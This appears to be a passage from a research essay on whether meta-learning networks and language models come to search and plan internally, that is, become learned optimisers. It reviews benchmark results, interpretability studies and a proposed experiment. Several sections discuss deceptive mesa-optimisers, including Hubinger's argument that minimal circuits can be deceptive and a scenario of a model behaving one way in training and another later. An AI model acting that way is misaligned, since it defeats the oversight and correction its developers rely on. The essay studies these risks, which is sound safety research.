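| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| UCB (ignores names) | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Two of the models did about as well as UCB when the names were random, but Qwen and OLMo did much worse than random choice when the names were misleading. Wang and colleagues' networks made a similar mistake when they continued to act as if their levers were correlated. Those networks had to pull a lever to apply that assumption, whereas a language model that relies on a name may never pull the lever that would show the name is misleading. Negative rewards made the models explore much more than positive rewards did, which Austin and colleagues attribute to an expectation about what rewards normally look like.

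*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) tested GPT-5 on a similar problem, in which a model repeatedly chooses which peer to give a job to. GPT-5 explored more than two other models did, but still often committed to one peer after a few early results.

One possible cause is that evidence can change a model's predictions without being used by the part of its computation that makes decisions. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) examines what models do when every explanation they are considering keeps failing. The models' predictions had shifted in response to the failures at 53% to 65% of the points where a reference learner would consider new explanations, yet ten of the thirteen models never chose to consider any at those points.

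None of these bandit studies covers the strongest models of autumn 2026, but other results show that current models still explore poorly on some harder tasks, though not on all. On the most difficult problems in *Openhagen Worlds*, a model called Sol succeeded in 71 of 84 cases, close to the 79 of an ideal experimenter, while two weaker models managed 32 and 7. The two weaker models ran similar numbers of experiments on most kinds of problem, so the amount of exploration alone does not explain the difference between them. In *RoboQuest* (2026), agents control a robot and must look for hidden information, and GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol failed most of the time. Between 66% and 74% of each model's failures began with missing evidence or a wrong decision, such as giving an answer before opening every hiding place. The rest came from clumsy movements and accidental disturbances.

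### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, puts an agent into small interactive environments and leaves it to find out how they work. People can solve all of them. When the benchmark was released in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.50%, according to the April revision of the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. In July, the foundation's page *Claude Opus 5* reported a score of 30.16% for that model. In September, its page *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% for Astra on the Standard harness, which the foundation uses to compare models from different companies.

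*Learn2Play Bench* (2026) measures improvement more directly, by having agents repeatedly play 20 games with hidden rules. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 61.0, with a best score of 80.1. The human player with the highest best score averaged 53.5 and reached 84.3. On a measure of improvement over repeated play, GPT-6 Astra gained 23.8 points and the same human player gained 21.6. The agents' methods differed widely in the logs. In a game about a king's tastes in food, stronger models tested their ideas about the rules and revised them when the results didn't fit, while GPT-5 Mini in one run kept choosing dishes by their position on the menu.

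These results are strong evidence that agents can adapt with frozen weights, over a much wider range of tasks than AdA's simulated world. They are much weaker evidence of how the agents adapt. An agent could reach the same score by building a model of the game and comparing plans, by recognising that the game resembles one from its training, or by trying actions and repeating what works. The rise from 0.50% to 62.7% in six months does not show which explanation is right, because developers changed the models and their training in ways that could have improved all three abilities.

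### Search in written reasoning

Unlike an RL² agent, a language model can write out its reasoning before it acts. Suppose a model repairing a program writes that changing a settings file would fix the error but break another feature, while rewriting one function would fix the error without breaking the feature. It then rewrites the function. The model has written out two options and a predicted result for each, then chosen one. If its choice depends on those predictions, this is search in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, and a clearer case than the Sokoban network.

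It is also easier to test, because a researcher can change a predicted result in the text and see whether the model picks the other option. If it doesn't, the written comparison probably played no part in the choice. Some written reasoning involves no search. In one of ORBIT's mazes, the model recalled that going up had failed earlier and decided to explore to the right instead, without predicting where either direction would lead.

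Training can produce such reasoning without rewarding it directly. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) treats each written thought as an action that changes the agent's internal state but not its environment. If certain thoughts lead the agent to act better, training that rewards only the final result will make those thoughts more common. For this to work, the agent must already have useful behaviours that the thoughts can trigger. A language model has learned many from human writing, which may explain why so little extra training is enough.

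It is then less clear what the optimiser is, but the network together with its text is a better candidate than the network alone. Training shaped only the network, which generates and judges the options, and the text does nothing until the network reads it. But the network writes only a word or a fragment at a time, and a long comparison depends on earlier results that it could not recover if it had not written them down. The text stores these results, as the hidden state does in RL², and nobody separates that network from its hidden state when asking what it computes.

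Many agents also have a third component, the harness. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines such an agent as a language model plus a harness, the code that assembles its prompts, runs its commands and manages its memory. The harness can matter a great deal. On the same day, ARC Prize reported 62.7% for Astra and 99.9% for the same model on a harness with context-management features designed by OpenAI.

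Whether a search counts as mesa-optimisation depends partly on where it comes from. If a harness makes the model list options and then picks the highest-rated one, engineers wrote the search, as they did with MAML's inner loop. If a user asks the model to compare flights and find the cheapest, the user has specified both the search and its criterion, and a different request would change the criterion but not the weights. A model that compares plans because doing so earned reward in training is much closer to what Hubinger and colleagues meant by mesa-optimisation, especially if its criterion differs from the one in the request.

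### Planning that the model does not write down

A model may also plan without writing the plan down. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes rhyming couplets. When the first line ended in "grab it", internal features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active before the model had written any of the second line. The second line normally ended in "rabbit", but when the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit".

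The network thus represented two possible endings and wrote a line that led to one of them, which is planning in a modest sense. This meets part of the test applied to the Sokoban network, because the options compete and changing them changes the output. But the experiment doesn't show that the network compared the lines each ending would produce. It may have picked the ending with the stronger association and then written towards it.

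A 2026 Anthropic paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, gives some idea of how much a model can hold in its activations this way. It introduces a tool that describes activations by the words they make the model more likely to produce later. In the middle layers of several Claude models, the tool found about 25 such concepts active at a time. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, a model internally represented "spider" before answering 8. Replacing "spider" with "ant" in that internal representation changed the answer to 6. Similar replacements worked in 54% to 70% of cases across 50 questions.

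Removing the most active concepts left simple classification intact but destroyed the models' ability to reason in several steps. On mathematics problems, the damage was far smaller when the model wrote out its working. This supports treating the text as part of the reasoning system, since the model can keep intermediate results either in the text or in its activations. It also suggests that, with so few concepts active at once, a model would struggle to search over many long plans without writing.

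However, the experiments traced single chains of inference, not competing plans, and the tool recognises only concepts that a single word or word fragment can express. The researchers also acknowledge that well-practised behaviour may bypass these concepts. A planner trained by reinforcement learning on millions of tasks, like the one in the Sokoban network, might therefore leave little trace in either the text or the part of the network that this tool can read.

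## Could meta-learning systems show that learned optimisers arise convergently?

Suppose that networks with different architectures, trained by different methods on different tasks, all came to search internally. Engineers would then have to expect search in future systems even if they never asked for it. Biologists call evolution convergent when separate lineages arrive at the same solution, as birds, bats and insects did with wings. The case for expecting learned optimisers to be convergent in this sense comes mostly from Hubinger and colleagues and has three premises:

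1. No network can do well on a broad enough range of tasks by storing answers.
2. Search is a compact procedure that works across such a range.
3. Training favours compact procedures that generalise.

If all three hold, broad enough training should produce networks that search. Nobody has proved a theorem of this kind. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (Altair, 2024) explores when agent-like behaviour implies agent-like structure, but the project was too short to find and prove a theorem.

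### Ruling out stored answers

*Ruling Out Lookup Tables* makes the premise about stored answers precise. It compares a program that computes a function with one that looks up each answer in a table. The program that computes the function stays the same length however many inputs an experimenter tries. The table has to hold every input and output, so it grows with the number of tests. Even with the best compression, the number of bits it needs is at least

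$$L = \sum_i n_i \log_2 \frac{T}{n_i},$$

where $T$ is the total number of entries and $n_i$ is how often the $i$-th distinct entry appears. Four inputs with four different outputs make eight distinct entries of three bits each, or 24 bits.

For example, the DRC(3,3) network that plays Sokoban has 1.29 million weights, which take up about 41 million bits at 32 bits each. A lookup table could store its outputs compactly because Sokoban has only four moves, but it would still need an entry for every position. If the four moves are equally common, the table outgrows the network at about 1.7 million positions. A network of this size that chose correctly in two million positions could not be a plain lookup table.

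Ruling out a lookup table leaves every other algorithm possible, including many hybrids that combine a table with other computation. For example, a program can handle infinitely many inputs with a ten-entry table if it reduces any whole number to its last digit and then looks up that digit's square. The bandit player with a running score is a similar hybrid. One commenter on the essay remarked that almost all real programs mix tables and algorithms, and that which algorithm a program uses usually matters more than whether it is a table.

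### Does variety favour search?

Hubinger and colleagues offer a simple model of why varied tasks might favour search. They measure optimisation in bits, where one bit halves the number of remaining options, so choosing one policy out of eight takes three bits. Training can supply $P$ bits in total. It can spend $f(x)$ of them on building a network that does $x$ bits of optimisation itself on each task. It divides the rest among $N$ tasks, each of which needs a completely different policy. The best choice is then

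$$x^* = \arg\max_x \left[\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x\right].$$

The table works this out for invented values, with $P$ = 1,000,000 and $f(x) = 10x^2$.

| Number of tasks | Bits per task if training does all the work | Best value of $x$ | Bits per task at that value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100,000 | 0.5 | 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 1,025 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 316 | 316 |

Training can prepare a network for each task individually when there are only ten, but with 10,000 tasks it works best when devoted entirely to producing a network that can learn what to do on its own.

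This depends on every task needing its own policy. There are infinitely many two-armed bandits, but one rule for tracking rewards can work for all of them, so in the model's terms $N$ is 1 and nearly all the optimisation should happen during training. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of $N$ is vague, because tasks can differ in their details but share their main features.

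The model also doesn't require the network's contribution to come from search. In the bandit with eleven levers, the payout of the last lever narrows ten possible levers to one. That is 3.3 bits of optimisation during the task, which a table with a dozen entries can do. So the model supports the claim that varied tasks favour networks that do more of the work at run time, but this work could be inference as easily as search.

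The argument is more convincing for tasks with many branching possibilities, where the right action depends on a long chain of consequences. Hubinger and colleagues' examples are chess, Go and shogi, for which engineers wrote tree searches by hand because learned rules of thumb were not enough. Tic-tac-toe, by contrast, can be played perfectly with a few simple rules. Most tasks that researchers have used to study meta-learning, such as bandits and regression, are closer to tic-tac-toe in this respect.

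### Is search compact, and does training care?

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the premise about compactness with a single long maze. Listing every turn in a path with 10,000 turns might take 20,000 bits, while a general maze-solving program could be much shorter. A training process that strongly favoured short programs might therefore produce a solver for all mazes, even if it trained on only that maze.

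However, a short program does not always fit compactly into a network. Information in a transformer only moves upwards through the layers, and the layers do not share weights (NicholasKees and janus, 2022, *Searching for Search*). A transformer that has to evaluate ten positions one after another must therefore learn the evaluation procedure separately in each layer that uses it. The number of layers also limits how many steps the search can take. The DRC avoids both problems because it runs the same weights many times. A language model that writes out its reasoning partly avoids them, since it runs all its layers again for each word. Search may therefore be compact in one architecture and bulky in another, which weakens the case for convergence across architectures.

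It is also unclear how far gradient descent favours compactness. Joe Carlsmith, who wrote a report on AI systems that scheme against their developers, complains that discussions of simplicity are often vague about what it means and how training selects for it. Hubinger defines simplicity by the length of the code needed to write down an algorithm. But gradient descent adjusts a network whose size and running time engineers have already fixed. Leaving weights unused would not make the network smaller or faster, so training could just as well use them for shortcuts.

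Defenders of the premise can reply that training is more likely to find an algorithm that needs few weights, because the other weights are free to vary and so many more settings of the weights implement it. This is plausible, but some of Gibson and colleagues' Markov-chain networks learned the general solution first and then lost it, which is a reason not to rely on this argument.

Hubinger and colleagues list several other features that might matter. These are hypotheses, and they had no experiments to support them in 2019.

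| Feature | Expected effect on mesa-optimisation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on running time | Less likely | Training gains by working out results in advance |
| Memory from one step to the next | More likely | The network can save intermediate results and compute for longer |
| Larger capacity | More likely | Training can choose from a wider range of algorithms |
| Search built in by engineers | Less likely | A second search would add little |
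| People in the environment | More likely | Predicting people may require a model of how they choose |

Many meta-learning agents have a memory, and all of them train on varied tasks. This makes them a favourable place to look for learned search, though not a representative one. If search were rare even in these agents, the argument that learned optimisers arise convergently would be much weaker.

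### Can training get there?

The three premises leave out a condition that Hubinger and colleagues call reachability. Gradient descent improves a network in small steps, so it can arrive at a search algorithm only if there is a series of small changes to the weights that improves performance almost all the way. Part of a search algorithm may be useless, because a network has to both generate plans and evaluate them to benefit from either.

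*Decoupling Search and Learning in Neural Net Training* (2025) describes a related limit of gradient descent, which settles on a single solution and doesn't explore other regions where different solutions might exist. If it reaches a shortcut first, it won't find better search algorithms in those other regions.

The Sokoban network suggests how training might overcome this obstacle. A rule that extends a route by one square is useful on its own because it improves the next move. Training can then add better rules for extending routes and suppressing weaker ones, each of which brings its own benefit. Some kinds of search probably can't be built up this way. For example, an algorithm that compares complete plans by their total value may have to be mostly in place before it helps at all.

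### The debate about the smallest circuit

Before "mesa-optimiser" became the usual term, some AI safety researchers used the word "daemon". *Open question* (Christiano, 2018) asked whether the smallest boolean circuit that solves a problem can be a daemon. A boolean circuit is a fixed arrangement of simple logic gates. Its size limits how much it can compute, so choosing the smallest circuit selects for less computation rather than a shorter program.

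Christiano suspected that the smallest circuit that predicts well would not contain a daemon, roughly an agent with its own goals. Such an agent makes good predictions only because it has worked out that doing so serves its goals, and a smaller circuit could skip that reasoning and simply predict well. He named two obstacles to proving this. Nobody had a clear definition of a daemon, and an agent could be so thoroughly scrambled within a circuit that no efficient procedure could extract the useful part. His intuition also concerns only the agent's ulterior motive, so even if he is right, the smallest circuit could still search for good predictions.

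In June 2019, Hubinger and colleagues went further and conjectured that no smallest circuit could be a mesa-optimiser. Three months later, *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (Hubinger, 2019) used meta-learning to argue the opposite. Hubinger considers a large set of tasks, such as labelling an image using some training data, and assumes that the smallest circuit for the whole set works by searching for a good model and then running it. He also assumes that for at least one task, this search finds a model that behaves deceptively.

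The proof combines the tasks into one, which begins by drawing one of the original tasks at random and showing the agent which it is. A circuit does well on the combined task exactly when it does well on average over the original set, so the same circuit is the smallest for both. The combined task is therefore a single task whose smallest circuit is sometimes deceptive.

As a commenter noticed, the proof never uses the assumption that the circuit searches, or any property of deception, so it would work equally well for any other behaviour. It proves that a property of the smallest circuit for many tasks can also be a property of the smallest circuit for a single task. The claim that search is the most compact way to solve many tasks is purely an assumption.

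Another commenter disputed that assumption. They argued that people use machine learning to recognise images because they can't write a good program directly, but that such a program would run faster if they had one. Similarly, the smallest circuit could identify the task and then run a ready-made policy for it. Hubinger replied that with enough tasks, this would require too large a circuit. He gave the example of finding the lowest point of an arbitrary convex (bowl-shaped) function, where he thought it would be hard to do better than gradient descent. The commenter agreed that a table of policies would not work, but still expected a combination of very good heuristics to beat learning from scratch.

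Both can be right, depending on the functions. The lowest point of $ax^2 + bx + c$, with $a$ positive, is always at $-b/2a$, so a circuit for these functions only needs to compute that formula. Convex functions in general have no such formula, so a circuit would probably have to approach the answer step by step. Whether a preference for less computation favours search therefore depends on how much structure the tasks share.

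A commenter on Christiano's question gave a different counterexample. If a circuit has to predict an opponent's moves in a game, and the opponent chooses them by searching, the smallest accurate circuit may contain a copy of that search. The opponent could behave one way in the training games and another way later. The commenter anticipated the objection that anyone who asks for a model of an adversary will get an adversary. But language models learn to predict text written by people who plan, so the case is plausible.

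These arguments don't settle what real training produces, because gradient descent is not a search for the smallest circuit. The debate shows that a penalty on computation is not a proven safeguard against learned optimisers, but not that we should expect them to arise.

### Existence, frequency and near-universality

A result from a meta-learning system could support any of three claims, which need very different amounts of evidence.

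One claim is that training can produce a learned optimiser at all. A single well-understood network is enough to establish this, if nobody built the search into it. The Sokoban network nearly does, though there are doubts about its objective. No meta-learning agent is yet as clear a case of a planner that uses rules it has just discovered.

To support the stronger claim that learned optimisers are common under stated conditions, researchers have to train many networks under those conditions and count both those that search and those that don't. For example, all five of Taufeeque and colleagues' Sokoban networks had plan extension kernels, but if only 55% of such networks developed them, five out of five would still happen about one time in twenty.

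The convergence argument depends on the stronger claim that learned optimisers appear under almost any conditions, so long as the tasks are broad enough. Running more random seeds cannot establish this, because the conditions stay the same. Researchers would have to vary the architecture, the training method and the tasks. Ideally, they would also try to find conditions under which learned optimisers do not appear, because each failed attempt would make the claim more credible.

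### Selection in the evidence

Laboratory meta-learning systems are a poor sample of the systems that training could produce, because their designers choose tasks that require adaptation, give the network a memory, and often include the reward in its input. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues expected that inducing mesa-optimisation in the systems of the time would require an artificial set-up designed for the purpose. Such a set-up can show that learned optimisers exist, but it provides little evidence of how often they arise when nobody is trying to produce them.

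Researchers also choose which networks to analyse. Both groups that examined the DRC chose an architecture already known to play better with extra thinking time, which is one of the signs of planning. Fang and Rajan analysed the best of several networks. Selecting networks this way is sensible for finding an interesting mechanism, but it would overstate how common the mechanism is.

Publication probably adds to the bias. Suppose 20 teams each examine a different system, and search is present in two of the systems. If the teams that examined those two both publish, but only three of the other 18 do, readers will see search in two systems out of five, or 40%, when the true figure is 10%.

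Tests for search can also be biased towards missing it. NicholasKees and janus warn that a researcher trying to test whether a network considers candidate solutions may instead test whether it represents them in a form that a linear probe can read. A network could also search without representing a complete solution. For example, a person planning a shopping trip might find a free hour before choosing a shop, which rules out most plans without considering them one by one. Failure to find a list of candidates is therefore weak evidence against search.

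### The human brain as evidence

People search for plans, and evolution produced the brains that do it. Hubinger and colleagues use this as their main illustration, treating evolution as the base optimiser and reproductive success as its objective. They call the comparison an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, but they don't expect it to hold up under close scrutiny.

The evolution of human brains is weak evidence of convergence. Human brains all come from one lineage, so billions of them count as a single case. Evolution also produced plants, which live in the same varied world and survive with fixed responses. Hubinger and colleagues explain that an organism without a nervous system has to rely on simple policies that suit many environments. That may be right, but it means that a varied environment was not enough to produce planning. There is also a selection effect,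 since only a species that can plan will ask where planning came from.

Evolution is under pressure to find compact designs because it selects DNA, which has to specify how to build a brain with far more connections than the genome has letters. Hubinger and colleagues call this an "information funnel". Gradient descent avoids this particular pressure because it sets each weight directly. A meta-learning system would be a closer parallel to evolution if its outer process chose only the architecture or the learning rule and had to find one that worked for many problems.

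If Wang and Kurth-Nelson's prefrontal cortex hypothesis is correct, part of the brain's ability to plan could come from learning within a lifetime. That would make the brain more relevant to meta-learning, but it would still be only one case.

### A study that would bear on convergence

An experiment designed to estimate how often search appears would give better evidence. The researchers would first have to decide what counts as search. Hubinger told AXRP in 2021 that optimisation is "notoriously difficult to define", but they could reuse the test for the Sokoban network, which requires a network to choose between options by where they lead. Fixing the definition in advance would stop them from adjusting it to fit their results.

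The tasks could be mazes with loops, inner walls and coloured doors. The effect of each colour, such as locking the door behind the agent or leading to another room, would change from maze to maze. The agent would explore during one episode and have to reach a goal in the next, so any planning would have to use rules it had just learned. Some agents would instead train on open mazes, where walking towards the goal always works. If search appeared just as often in those agents, the need to foresee consequences could not be the cause.

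An experiment with four architectures, three training methods, four sizes of task pool and ten random seeds for each combination would produce 480 networks. At least one training method should differ substantially from gradient descent, for example by selecting among a population of networks. The researchers would choose all the settings beforehand and report every run.

Researchers would also need networks whose algorithms they already knew. Some would have a search built in, disguised by mixing up their activations, and others would follow fixed rules. Analysts who didn't know which was which would apply the same tools to all of them. The share of built-in searches they found would show how strongly a failure to find search in another network suggests that it has none.

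Search and shortcuts would lead to different mistakes. A network that searches three junctions ahead should avoid dead ends up to that depth, even in layouts unlike those in training, but make mistakes with deeper ones, even in familiar layouts. A network that relies on shortcuts should do well in familiar layouts and badly in unfamiliar ones, however deep the dead ends are. The test mazes should therefore vary the depth of dead ends and the familiarity of layouts independently.

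A further test would be to give the network larger mazes and extra computing steps before it moves. If it searches, the extra steps should help it cope with somewhat deeper dead ends. For the test to be fair, training should occasionally repeat an observation, so that waiting is not new to the network.

Finally, the researchers would edit the goal inside the network. NicholasKees and janus argue that a general search procedure should take its target as an input, separate from the rest of the procedure. If so, replacing the represented goal with another location should send the agent there by an efficient route, in mazes it has never seen. The new goal should lie behind a wall, because otherwise an agent that merely walks towards its goal would pass the test. Random edits of the same size would show how much of the effect comes from disturbing the network. Editing the network's representation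 of what a door does would test whether the agent also uses predicted consequences.

The same edits could show whether networks trained from different seeds learn the same objective. Like the agents that followed either the reward or the flash, these networks could behave identically in training but search for different things, which would matter a lot for safety.

| Result | What it would imply |
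|---|---|
| Search in nearly all networks once the task pool is large enough | Strong support for convergence on tasks of this kind |
| Search in some architectures or training methods only | Learned search exists, but designers may be able to avoid it |
| Search in some seeds but not others | Its frequency can be estimated, but task variety does not determine the outcome |
| Good performance without search, although the tools find most planted searches | Evidence against the convergence argument at this scale |
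| Good performance without search, and the tools miss most planted searches | Little evidence either way |
| Poor performance on the harder mazes | Training failed, so the premise about stored answers was never put to the test |

If none of the ten seeds in one condition produced a network that searched, the true frequency of search in that condition could still be as high as 26%. At that frequency, all ten networks would lack search about one time in twenty. If the tools detected only half of the planted searches, the true frequency could be as high as 52%. Consistent null results across many conditions would lower these upper limits, but only for networks of the size tested. A larger network might still cross a threshold, as Kirsch and colleagues' transformers did when they began to generalise.

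Even finding search in nearly all 480 networks would not show that training on conversation or image recognition produces it, because mazes are among the tasks where search has the clearest advantage over stored answers. The researchers would have to repeat the study on tasks where the advantage is smaller to find out where search stops appearing.
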